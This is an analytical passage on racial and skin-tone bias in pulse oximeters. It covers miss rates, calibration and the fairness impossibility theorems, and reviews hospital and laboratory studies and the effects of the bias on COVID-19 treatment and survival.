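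With so much variation, a correction based on the average patient is wrong for many individuals. Suppose an oximeter reads 1 point too high in half of a group and 3 points too high in the other half. If we subtract the average error of 2 points, the oximeter will read 1 point too low in the first half and still read 1 point too high in the second. The people with the darkest skin would still have the most missed cases.

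Marlar and colleagues also found no clinically significant difference in accuracy between Black and white patients, but this does not rule out the need for a correction. The average errors differed by about 0.7 points, and in EXAKT, shifts of around a point accompanied large gaps in miss rates. Only 20 of the 4,030 pairs showed occult hypoxemia, too few to compare groups. Masimo, which makes the oximeter technology in the study, sponsored all the trials the patients came from.

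Patwari and colleagues suggest that the racial category may explain some of the wider spread. American law long counted anyone with any Black ancestry as Black, so oximeter errors probably vary widely within the category. If so, a correction based on measured skin tone could remove part of the noise that makes a correction based on race fail. Some noise might remain, because the AUC tended to fall with darker skin even in EXAKT, which measured skin tone directly.

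There is little data for building a correction based on skin tone. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review of 44 oximetry studies, found that only 11 had measured skin tone, in 1.1% of all participants. Hospital records seldom include skin tone. Matos, Struja and colleagues (2024) also warn in *BOLD*, which introduced the dataset Karli and Unluturk used, that hospitals take blood samples at different rates from different groups. That makes it hard to estimate how often oximeters miss hypoxemia in each group, and so how large a correction should be.

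A single number would not be enough, because the difference in bias between Black and white patients varies with the oxygen reading. In Patwari and colleagues' data, the difference was 0.93 points at readings of 97–100% and about 1.7 points at readings of 87–96%. It also varies between devices, and an average from records pooled across 208 hospitals may not suit any particular hospital.

A more flexible model may not transfer to other hospitals either. Sato, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies*, trained a model on eICU records to predict when SpO2 would be at least 3 points above SaO2. Its inputs included race, vital signs and ventilator use. The AUC was 0.73 on other eICU records but only 0.56, little better than guessing, on records from a Boston hospital. After the researchers adjusted the model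 using earlier records from that hospital, the AUC was 0.70 on later records from that hospital.

Finally, Patwari and colleagues point out that American medicine has used such corrections to justify treating Black patients as less in need of care. A higher alarm level would instead lead to more checks for Black patients, so this history is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the correction would cause harm.

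### When the patients differ and the device does not

Miss rates can differ between groups even if an oximeter works equally well on everyone. Suppose hypoxemia means an SaO2 of 92% or less, the alarm goes off at an SpO2 of 92% or less, and readings have a spread of 2 points. The device will miss many patients with an SaO2 of 91%, because a reading that is slightly too high is enough to prevent the alarm, but very few at 88%. If most cases in group A are at 91% and most in group B are at 88%, group A will have a much higher miss rate.

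| | Group A, no bias | Group B, no bias | Group B, reads 1 point high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases at an SaO2 of 91% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of cases at an SaO2 of 88% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate at 91% | 31% | 31% | 50% |
| Miss rate at 88% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Overall miss rate | 25% | 8% | 15% |

In the first two columns, the overall miss rates are 25% and 8%, although the device treats equally ill patients identically. The third column is more worrying because the device reads too high in group B and misses more of that group's patients at each saturation, yet group B still has the lower overall miss rate. An auditor who insisted on equal overall miss rates would raise the alarm level for group A, whose readings are correct.

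Corbett-Davies and Goel make this objection to error-rate criteria in general. In their terms, a fair decision rule applies the same standard to everyone at the margin, where the decision could go either way. Error rates also depend on people far from the margin, whose numbers vary between groups. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Their example is a court that detains defendants who seem likely to commit a violent crime. If the police start arresting many more low-risk Black people for minor drug offenses, and the court releases them all, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls even though nothing has improved for anyone. A monitor's false alarm rate for one group would fall in the same way if a health service lent oximeters to many more healthy people in that group.

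Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one risk threshold to everyone. If correct decisions cost nothing, an alarm is worthwhile when the patient's risk r of having hypoxemia satisfies

r ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should go off whenever the risk is at least 10%.

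This is a serious objection to making overall error rates equal, but it doesn't justify the oximeters in use today. Using one SpO2 threshold for everyone doesn't amount to using one risk threshold, because the same reading can mean a higher risk in a patient with darker skin. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss a similar case using data from a Florida county, where women who scored 7 on a widely used crime-prediction tool reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. They argue that the estimates should take sex into account, since ignoring it overstates the risk that women will reoffend. The same reasoning would favor taking skin tone into account when interpreting SpO2, if doing so made the estimates more accurate.

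### Comparing patients at the same SaO2

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyze when even the best possible model will perform differently across groups. They describe two simple situations where a disease produces the signs that a model uses. In "label shift", the disease is more common in one group but produces the same signs in both. A model that doesn't use group membership then has the same error rates in both groups. In "presentation shift", the disease is equally common in both groups but produces different signs, and error rates generally differ.

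An oximeter that reads too high in dark skin is an example of presentation shift. A difference in severity between groups is another, if the auditor records hypoxemia only as yes or no, because patients at 88% produce lower readings than patients at 91%. The auditor can't tell the two apart from the yes-or-no record. Hardt and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own criteria. They construct one situation in which the best score depends directly on group membership and another in which it depends only on a relevant trait such as income. They show that no test using only outcomes, groups and scores can distinguish these situations.

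For oximetry there is a good reply, because the reference is a number. Auditors can compare miss rates among patients with the same SaO2:

P(alarm | SaO2 = x, A) = P(alarm | SaO2 = x, B), for every x

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds for outcomes of any kind, including continuous ones, and the formula is their definition with SaO2 as the outcome. This version also fits the moral premise better than the yes-or-no version, since people with the same SaO2 are equally ill in the respect that the monitor is supposed to detect. In the table, the unbiased device meets the criterion and the biased one does not.

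When there are too few patients at each saturation level, auditors can reweight the data instead. Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighting the whole population to resemble each group in some relevant respect, then comparing the result with the group's actual performance. A simpler version gives group A the case mix of group B, with 20% of cases at 91% saturation and 80% at 88%. This lowers group A's miss rate from 25% to 8%. The 15% in the third column is clearly too high compared with that 8%.

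EXAKT used a regression to hold SaO2 constant when comparing miss rates and false alarm rates, so differences in how low the patients' oxygen was are unlikely to explain the gaps. Patwari and colleagues pooled all cases below 88%. If the Black patients in their data were more often just below that cut-off, some of the gap between 22% and 30% would reflect case mix. Similarly, a larger number of Black patients just above the cut-off would have raised their false alarm rate. But the differences in bias and spread make it unlikely that case mix fully explains the gaps.

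The comparison works only if auditors hold SaO2 constant, rather than SpO2. Among patients with the same SpO2, the alarm goes off for everyone or for no one, so comparing them could never reveal a biased oximeter. Pfohl and colleagues warn more generally that controlling for a model's inputs can make a badly fitted model look fair. They also show that selection can invalidate comparisons with or without such controls, so holding SaO2 constant doesn't solve the problem of staff drawing blood mainly from patients with low readings.

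Patients with the same SaO2 can still differ in other ways, such as blood flow to the fingers. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of skin tone should hold blood flow constant too. A hospital deciding whether its monitor is good enough should be more careful about adjusting for blood flow. If poor blood flow is more common in one group and makes the oximeter miss more cases of low oxygen in that group, the adjustment would remove that harm from the audit, but the oximeter would still miss those cases.

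## What a reassuring reading means in each group

An auditor with blood samples can compare patients at the same SaO2, but a nurse on the ward has only the oximeter reading. If it shows 94%, the nurse needs to know how likely the patient is to have hypoxemia anyway, and whether that likelihood depends on the patient's skin color.

### Calibration and the false omission rate

Calibration within groups requires a reading to imply the same risk in every group. For every reading x,

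P(hypoxemia | SpO2 = x, A) = P(hypoxemia | SpO2 = x, B)

Error rates measure how often the monitor is wrong among patients with a given condition. Calibration concerns how likely patients with a given reading are to have the condition. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls a risk score calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires the scores to be correct, so that 10% of the people in each group with a score of 10% have the condition. Only the first definition fits an oximeter reading, because the reading is not a probability, but the second fits an AI model that outputs a risk.

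For a monitor that sounds an alarm or stays silent, the matching measure is the false omission rate, the share of people without an alarm who have the condition. In the earlier example, 830 of the 1,000 home users got no alarm and 20 of those had hypoxemia, so the false omission rate was 2.4%. The miss rate was 20%, because 100 users had hypoxemia and the monitor missed 20 of them. Those 20 were 2% of all users.

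Researchers have reported the results of all three calculations as "occult hypoxemia". *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* found at least five definitions of the term among 18 studies of hospital records. Only three of those studies divided by the number of truly hypoxemic patients or readings, which gives the miss rate. Figures calculated with the other denominators depend on how common hypoxemia is.

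The American Pharmacists Association's *Study confirms racial bias with pulse oximeters* describes a study of 774 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Among children whose SaO2 was below 88%, the oximeter read 92% or more in 12% of Black children and 4% of white children. Among children with readings of 92% or more, 5% of Black children and 1% of white children had an SaO2 below 88%. These two sets of rates have different denominators, so a rate of the first kind from one study is not comparable with a rate of the second kind from another.

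### Why equal error rates can conflict with calibration

With p, m and f again standing for the base rate, miss rate and false alarm rate, the false omission rate w is

w = pm ÷ (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose a monitor has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Each group has 2,000 patients, but hypoxemia is three times as common in group B.

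| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 15% |
| Patients with hypoxemia | 100 | 300 |
| Missed | 20 | 60 |
| Correctly left alone | 1,805 | 1,615 |
| All patients without an alarm | 1,825 | 1,675 |
| False omission rate | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 46% | 74% |

The lack of an alarm is wrong more than three times as often in group B, although the monitor makes errors at the same rates in both groups. Rearranging the formula shows what it would take to remove the difference:

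m = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (w ÷ (1 − w)) × (1 − f)

If both groups have a false alarm rate of 5% and a false omission rate of 1.1%, the miss rate must be 20% in group A and 6% in group B. So when base rates differ, a monitor with equal false alarm rates can't equalize both the miss rate and the false omission rate unless it misses nobody.

Chouldechova proved the equivalent result for the share of alarms that are correct. If v is that share,

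f = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − v) ÷ v) × (1 − m)

If v is the same in both groups (a criterion called predictive parity) and the base rates differ, the miss rates and false alarm rates can't both be equal across the groups. The proof grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova showed that this difference in base rates, combined with predictive parity, made the error rates unequal.

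Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They showed that a score can meet three requirements at once only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The requirements are calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people with the condition, and likewise among people without it.

Calibrated scores in a group must add up to the group's number of cases. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 5%, the scores add up to 50. If the 50 people with hypoxemia have an average score of 60%, their scores add up to 30, which leaves 20 for the other 950 people, an average of 2.1%. At a base rate of 15%, the scores add up to 150. If the people with hypoxemia again average 60%, their scores add up to 90, which leaves 60 for the other 850, an average of 7.1%. The two groups can have the same average score both for people with hypoxemia and for people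 without it only if everyone with hypoxemia scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The same limit applies to doctors' risk estimates.

These results are no excuse for an oximeter that reads too high in dark skin. When base rates are equal, an oximeter can have both equal miss rates and equal false omission rates across groups, and this one has neither. For example, at a base rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 5%, doubling the miss rate from 20% to 40% raises the false omission rate from 1.1% to 2.2%.

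### Reassuring readings in hospital records

According to Marlar and colleagues, a 2020 letter by Sjoding and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* revived interest in skin color and oximetry. Sjoding's team used records of adults who received oxygen at the University of Michigan's hospital in early 2020, and of intensive-care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They looked only at oximeter readings of 92–96% and counted how often a blood sample taken within ten minutes showed an SaO2 below 88%.

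Valbuena and colleagues used the same SaO2 cut-off and time limit for 30,039 pairs from general wards of the Veterans Health Administration, but included every reading of 92% or more. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, a study at one Michigan hospital, did the same. The percentages below are shares of the readings in the second column.

| Patients | Readings counted | Black patients: SaO2 below 88% | White patients: SaO2 below 88% |
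|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan adults | 92–96% | 11.7% (88 of 749) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| Intensive care, 178 hospitals | 92–96% | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |
| Veterans on general wards | 92% or more | 19.6% (1,144 of 5,852) | 15.6% (2,823 of 18,157) |
| Michigan children | 92% or more | 9.6% (159 of 1,651) | 5.8% (352 of 6,058) |

In every row, a reassuring reading was wrong more often for Black patients. This error rate is the one that matters to a nurse reading the display, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the oximeter, because hypoxemia may also have been more common among the Black patients.

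Odds make it easier to separate the two. (A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.) A reassuring reading multiplies a patient's odds of hypoxemia by m ÷ (1 − f). If the oximeter had the same error rates in both groups, this factor would be the same for both, so any difference in odds after the reading would come from a difference before it.

Among the Michigan adults, the odds of hypoxemia after a reassuring reading were 3.6 times as high for Black patients. Base rates alone could explain this only if hypoxemia had been much more common among them, for instance 28% compared with 10%. Adjusting for age, sex and a score of cardiovascular illness hardly changed the result. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, was also lower for Black patients (0.84, compared with 0.89), so the oximeter probably caused at least part of the gap.

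Among the veterans the odds were only 1.3 times as high, which a modest difference in base rates could produce. A quarter of the Black patients' samples had an SaO2 of 89.0% or less, while the same share of white patients' samples had 89.9% or less, so low oxygen seems to have been slightly more common among Black patients. But the oximeters read 4.0 points too high on average for Black patients and 2.3 points too high for white patients, so the difference in base rates and the larger error for Black patients probably both contributed.

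Valbuena and colleagues estimated that the racial difference meant 573,000 additional instances of occult hypoxemia among Black patients over seven years. They assumed that reassuring readings without a blood sample were wrong as often as those with one. This assumption is probably far too pessimistic, because staff measured SaO2 in blood samples less than twice per 1,000 patient-days of oximetry, presumably when they already suspected a problem.

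The same study examined whether one blood sample can indicate how reliable later oximeter readings will be. When the first sample of the day closely matched the oximeter, an estimated 2.7% of white patients and 12.9% of Black patients had an SaO2 below 88% at a later reading of 92%. After a large first discrepancy, the figure for white patients was 32.0%, so a mismatch is a useful warning. It is uncertain whether a match is less reassuring for Black patients, because the 95% confidence interval for the 12.9% runs from below zero to 29%.

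The data on children show where calibration fails. The table gives the share of readings in each band with an SaO2 below 88%.

| Oximeter reading | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| 88–91% | 69.8% (74 of 106) | 56.3% (188 of 334) |
| 92–96% | 29.3% (127 of 433) | 13.4% (248 of 1,845) |
| Above 96% | 2.6% (32 of 1,218) | 2.5% (104 of 4,213) |

Readings above 96% meant the same in both groups, but a reading of 92–96% was wrong more than twice as often for Black children. The overall figures of 9.6% and 5.8% average over these bands, and most of the readings are above 96%. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* cites a study of adults that found a smaller gap at readings of 92–95%, where the estimated probability of an SaO2 below 88% was 7.6% for Black patients and 4.7% for white patients.

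The children's figures also allow a rough estimate of the miss rates. Suppose every child with a reading below 88% had an SaO2 below 88%, which is plausible because the oximeters tended to read high. Then 24% of the pairs from Black children and 17% of those from white children showed hypoxemia. The oximeter read 92% or more in 33% of the hypoxemic pairs from Black children and 30% of those from white children. These miss rates were much closer than the false omission rates, so much of the difference in what a reassuring reading meant may have come from the base rates of hypoxemia. Black children were more often on ventilators (70%, compared with 58%), which fits this explanation.

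That doesn't show that the oximeters were fair. If the Black children's saturations were further below the cut-off, a fair device should have missed a smaller share of their cases of low saturation. Still, the study's evidence that the oximeters missed a larger share of Black children's cases is weaker than its evidence that a reassuring reading was less trustworthy for them.

### Studies that measured skin tone

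Starnes, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Pulse Oximetry and Skin Tone in Children (POSTer-Child)*, avoided several weaknesses of hospital records by measuring the skin tone of 320 patients under 21 with a spectrophotometer and recording readings from two oximeters at the exact moment of the blood sample, during heart catheterization. Among patients with a reading of 92% or more on the Nellcor device, SaO2 was below 88% in 4 of 56 with the darkest skin (7.1%) and none of 81 with the lightest. On the Masimo device, the figures were 5 of 60 (8.3%) and 3 of 88 (3.4%).

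With so few cases, one or two patients more or less would change these percentages a lot. The average errors are firmer evidence. The Nellcor device read 2.4 points too high in the darkest group and 0.9 points too high in the lightest, while the Masimo device read 3.7 and 1.4 points too high. On both devices, the errors also varied more in the darkest group.

In the 2026 analysis of OpenOximetry data in *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures*, readings of 90% or more with an SaO2 below 90% made up 6.6% of observations in people with light skin, 6.2% with medium skin and 18.9% with dark skin. These percentages appear to be shares of all observations in each group. If so, the share of reassuring readings that were wrong would be higher. The definition is broader than the one in the hospital studies because it includes errors as small as a reading of 90% at an SaO2 of 89%. The hospital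 studies counted only readings of 92% or more at an SaO2 below 88%, which requires an error of more than four points.

EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco, at first seems to contradict the others. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that the oximeters read a median of 1.7 points too low across 1,760 simultaneous pairs of readings, and read too high in 20% of observations. Abella (2025), in *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*, reports that after adjustment for other factors, the average error was −1.6 points for dark skin, −1.8 for medium and −2.2 for light.

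Dark skin still raised the reading by about half a percentage point compared with light skin, and overestimates were more common in patients with dark skin. But because the oximeters tended to read low, the increase brought the average reading closer to the true value. We can't tell from EquiOx how often reassuring readings were wrong in each group, because many saturations were above 90% and few patients had very dark skin (ConsultantLive, *Skin Pigmentation May Impact Capability of Pulse Oximeters*).

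Part of the difference between the EquiOx and POSTer-Child results may come from the reference value. EquiOx used functional saturation, which compares oxygenated hemoglobin with all the hemoglobin able to carry oxygen. POSTer-Child used fractional saturation, which also counts hemoglobin that can't carry oxygen in the total, such as hemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide. Fractional saturation is therefore lower, so the same oximeter reading is further above it. The choice of reference affects the average error and the number of occult cases, but it shouldn't create a difference between skin tones unless the groups differ in these other forms of hemoglobin.

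### Why some studies find no effect

Of the 44 studies in *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, 30 reported that oximeters were more likely to read too high in people with darker skin. But half of the 18 studies that recruited patients and tested them prospectively found no inaccuracy related to skin tone.

Some of the studies that found no difference by skin color had almost no chance of finding one. The largest, with 400 patients, included only one person with dark skin. Another tested 100 intensive-care patients who all had dark skin, so it had no lighter-skinned group for comparison, and most of their saturations were above 95%. A third, with 295 emergency patients, found no difference in average error but did find an unstable signal in 32% of patients with dark skin, compared with 11% of the others. A clinician may get no usable reading from a patient with an unstable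 signal, and comparing average errors doesn't measure that problem.

The study by Marlar and colleagues has similar limits. Its average SaO2 was 96.3%, and 90% of the measurements came from patients in the four lightest categories of its skin scale. They saw no association between error and skin color, but their figures suggest one. The average error rises at every step from the lightest category, where readings average 0.5 points too low, to the sixth, where they average 0.4 points too high. These six categories contain 98% of the measurements.

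The best evidence that a pulse oximeter can work nearly as well in dark skin comes from laboratories. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* (Khanna, Beard and colleagues, 2023) pooled 10,800 pairs of oximeter and arterial blood readings from 131 healthy volunteers. The volunteers wore sensors made by GE HealthCare, which employs some of the researchers. Average error differed between darker and lighter skin by 0.28 percentage points at saturations of 70–80%, and by less than 0.1 points above 80%. Only one pair combined an arterial saturation (SaO2) below 88% with an oximeter reading of 92–96%.

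But the researchers removed data recorded during movement or very poor blood flow, and their darker-skinned group didn't include anyone with the darkest skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, another laboratory study, notes that such tests leave out problems common in critically ill patients, including anemia and abnormal blood flow.

The spread of the errors differs greatly between the two settings. Suppose a patient has an SaO2 of 88%, and errors are normally distributed and similar at all saturations. With the average error and spread that Khanna and colleagues report for darker skin at 80–90% saturation, the oximeter would read 92% or more about 1% of the time. With the figures for Black veterans, it would do so about half the time. Some of the veterans' errors will reflect real changes in saturation during the minutes between the reading and the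 blood sample, so hospital records probably exaggerate the problem. Tests on healthy volunteers probably understate it.

Devices also differ, and hospital records often don't identify them. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* recommends that future hospital studies specify the manufacturer, model and sensor. Masimo has since announced a study of 50 intensive-care patients that found no cases of occult hypoxemia with its oximeter (Shryock, 2025, *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones*). That is encouraging, but the study is too small to rule out a real problem. Even if all 50 patients had had dark skin and reassuring readings, finding no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% of such patients.

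How researchers classify skin also matters. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, judging skin by eye often put people in the dark category when a spectrophotometer did not. Including people with medium skin in the dark group tends to hide an effect concentrated in the darkest skin, as it was in the OpenOximetry data.

Most of the negative findings are weak evidence against an effect, because the studies had few dark-skinned patients, few low saturations or both. Martin and colleagues had more of each, and found higher miss rates for people with darker skin on all five home oximeters. The laboratory results do show that the difference can be very small with some devices in good conditions.

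### An alarm and a displayed number

When base rates differ, the right fairness criterion depends on how staff use the monitor. If nobody is watching the display, an automatic alarm determines whether a patient gets help, so the criterion should be equal miss rates across groups at the same SaO2, with attention to false alarms.

A displayed number is evidence for someone else's decision, so calibration suits it better than equal error rates do. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) similarly suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker, and equal error rates to the person being judged. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that decision-makers need calibration because, if the same score means different risks in different groups, they have a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently. For an oximeter, this would mean adjusting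 each reading for the patient's race or skin tone.

However, strict calibration is too demanding a requirement for an oximeter. In the example with base rates of 5% and 15%, the lack of an alarm was less reassuring in group B only because more of its patients were ill. To make a reading mean the same in both groups, the device would have to read lower in group B at the same SaO2. It would then give wrong readings to compensate for a difference in illness rates, and the adjustment needed would vary from ward to ward.

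A more reasonable requirement is that a reading imply the same risk among patients who were equally likely to have low oxygen beforehand. Chouldechova notes that fairness criteria can be applied this way, among people who are alike in other respects. Base rates are then equal, so the impossibility results don't apply. The clinician judges the starting odds of hypoxemia from the patient's illness and breathing. In the example, the lack of an alarm multiplies those odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, whatever the patient's skin color. If an oximeter's readings are distributed the same way at each SaO2 in both groups, it can meet both this requirement and the one for alarms.

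An AI model that displays a risk of hypoxemia can itself take the patient's illness into account, so it should be calibrated in the full sense. But a calibrated score can still be more useful for one group than another. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, including 100 with hypoxemia, and the model's signal is noisier in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 50% | 160 (80 with hypoxemia) | 100 (50 with hypoxemia) |
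| All other patients | 840 (20 with hypoxemia) | 900 (50 with hypoxemia) |
| Score of the other patients | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Miss rate if an alarm goes off at 10% | 20% | 50% |

Every score is correct, and a clinician who sees 5.6% instead of 2.4% is right to be less reassured. But if the hospital connects the score to an alarm, the alarm misses half of the cases in group B. The base rates are equal here, so no theorem rules out doing better, and the way to do better is to improve the signal.

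### Calibration in smaller groups

A score can be calibrated for a whole group and wrong for parts of it. Suppose a model gives each of 400 dark-skinned patients a 5% risk of hypoxemia, and 20 of them have it, so the score is correct on average. The 20 cases could include 4 of the 200 patients with warm hands, a rate of 2%, and 16 of the 200 with cold hands, a rate of 8%. Checking calibration by skin tone alone would not reveal these errors.

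Multicalibration requires a score to be approximately calibrated in each of many groups, which may overlap, such as dark-skinned patients, women, and patients with cold hands. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that this is achievable if the groups are large enough. The resulting model needs to be only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups, and may lose little accuracy. One way to build such a model is to find a group in which the score is wrong, correct it for that group, and repeat until no large errors remain. In the example, the model would give 2% to the patients with warm hands and 8% to those with cold hands.

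Multicalibration would improve on correcting readings by race, because it could account for differences among people in the same racial category. But the model can correct only for groups that its data identify, and the data often don't record skin tone. It also needs enough blood samples from each group, including from patients with reassuring readings. The impossibility results still apply. If base rates differ between groups, a multicalibrated score's averages will also differ between groups among people with hypoxemia, among people without it, or both, unless the score predicts perfectly.

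## Effects of the errors on treatment and survival

A misleading reading harms a patient only if it changes the patient's care for the worse. How much harm a gap in miss rates causes therefore depends on what happens after the reading:

additional harm = additional missed cases × chance that a miss changes treatment × harm from that change

Suppose an oximeter misses 10 more cases per 100 people with hypoxemia in one group than in another. If half of those misses delay treatment, and the delay kills 2% of the people affected, the gap causes one additional death per 1,000 people with hypoxemia in the first group. If staff can tell from a patient's breathing that something is wrong, the same gap may cause no additional deaths.

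### Occult hypoxemia, organ damage and death

The largest study of outcomes, *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021), compares oximeter readings directly with deaths. It used records of 87,971 hospital stays from five US databases. The researchers paired the first arterial sample of each stay with the closest oximeter reading from the five minutes before it, and excluded readings below 88%. They defined occult hypoxemia, which they call hidden hypoxemia, as an SaO2 below 88% despite a reading of 88% or more.

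| | Died in hospital: occult hypoxemia | Died in hospital: no hypoxemia |
|---|---|---|
| Asian patients | 21.3% (20 of 94) | 15.7% |
| Black patients | 20.6% (369 of 1,789) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic patients | 24.1% (35 of 145) | 19.5% |
| White patients | 26.1% (738 of 2,831) | 15.0% |

Patients with occult hypoxemia also had more organ failure a day later, with an average SOFA score of 7.2 compared with 6.3 for the others (higher is worse). Both differences remained after adjustment for age, sex and the first SOFA score, although more than half of the stays had no SOFA score.

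These figures don't show that the oximeters' errors caused any deaths. Because Wong and colleagues left out oximeter readings below 88%, every patient with hypoxemia in the study had occult hypoxemia. The study therefore compares people who had low oxygen with people who didn't, and low oxygen is a sign of serious illness whether or not an oximeter detects it. The patients with occult hypoxemia had more lactate in their blood before the sample, which suggests that they were already sicker. Wong and colleagues say that severe illness could have caused both the misleading readings and the organ failure. Staff learned of the low oxygen from the blood sample, so any harm from not knowing would have to come mainly from the period before it, and nobody knows how long that was.

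Even if occult hypoxemia caused all the additional deaths, the racial gap in how often it occurred would have only a small effect on average survival. It was two percentage points more common in Black patients than in White patients. Multiplying that gap by the 5.9-point difference in deaths among Black patients gives about 1.2 additional deaths per 1,000 stays, and using the 11.1-point difference among White patients gives 2.2. That would be many deaths across a country's hospitals, but a study of ordinary size would be unlikely to detect such a small difference.

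### Delayed treatment for COVID-19

During the pandemic, many hospitals gave the drugs dexamethasone and remdesivir only to patients whose oxygen was below a set level. A researcher quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Common Medical Tool May Delay Treatment of Nonwhite Patients with COVID-19* calls oximeters "de facto gatekeepers" for treatment.

In an early study by Fawzy and colleagues, summarized by Medical Xpress (2022), staff recognized eligibility for the drugs at a rate 29% lower for Black patients and 23% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients. Overall, staff never recognized the eligibility of 23.7% of patients. But the researchers used a statistical model to estimate when patients' SaO2 fell low enough to qualify, and they measured when the oximeter showed eligibility, not when patients received the drugs.

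The same team then used measured SaO2 and actual treatment times in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They studied 8,635 patients at 186 US hospitals who had a reading of 94% or more on admission without extra oxygen. They called a patient's need for treatment unrecognized if the first blood sample showed an SaO2 below 94% while the oximeter read 94% or more, and recognized if both values were below 94%. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, the odds of an unrecognized need were 46% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients.

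Patients with an unrecognized need waited a median of 7.3 hours for treatment, compared with 6.5 hours for the others. Among Black patients, the medians were 9.5 hours for those with an unrecognized need and 7.4 hours for the others. Among White patients, they were 7.1 and 7.2 hours, but the difference between Black and White patients could easily be due to chance.

An unrecognized need was also associated with 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.2). A 48-minute delay seems too short to explain the higher odds. Staff may have sent some of them home too early because the patients' readings stayed too high, which would fit the slightly shorter stays in this group, but the study didn't test this.

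Deaths were, if anything, less common when the oximeter had missed the problem (odds ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.71 to 1.01). Missing a case may still cause harm that this comparison understates, because an oximeter is more likely to miss mild cases than severe ones. Suppose 100 patients have an SaO2 of 93% and 100 have an SaO2 of 85%, and that 10% of the milder group and 30% of the severe group die whether or not the oximeter detects the problem. If it misses 50 of the milder cases and 5 of the severe ones, 12% of the missed patients die, compared with 23% of the detected ones. Comparing missed cases with people who have normal oxygen can instead make the harm look too large.

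*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximeter Device Inaccuracy and Estimated Clinical Impact* (2023) used records from Sutter Health, a hospital network in Northern California. According to UCSF's *Pulse oximeters don't work as well on darker skin*, the study found that oximeter errors could have delayed Black patients' COVID-19 treatment by 4.5 hours.

### Oxygen and transfers to intensive care

Staff also use the reading to decide how much oxygen to give. *Racial Disparities in Care Tied to Differences in Pulse Oximeter Performance* (Brigham and Women's Hospital, 2022) describes a study by Gottlieb and colleagues of just over 3,000 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, all given oxygen through a nasal tube. At the same SaO2, the oximeters read higher for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than for white patients, and the white patients received more oxygen. One would expect this if staff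 adjusted the flow to reach a target reading. But only 207 of the patients were Black, and the researchers had no measurements of skin tone.

An error at this stage can also affect later decisions. Crooks, West and colleagues (2024), in *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen to guide medical treatment*, warn that reserving a drug for patients who are on oxygen may introduce bias against non-white patients. A patient whose reading is too high may not get oxygen, and may therefore not qualify for the drug.

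*Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* examined 748 COVID-19 patients when a large teaching hospital moved them to intensive care. Oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but median arterial saturation was 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in patients classified as Black or mixed, and 91.6% in those classified as Indian or Pakistani. White patients took 26 breaths a minute on average, compared with 31 and 30 in the other two groups. So patients with similar readings were not equally ill, which suggests that staff waited longer to transfer some of them. The faster breathing should have been visible without an oximeter, though, so other causes of delay may have contributed.

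### Why the association is hard to interpret

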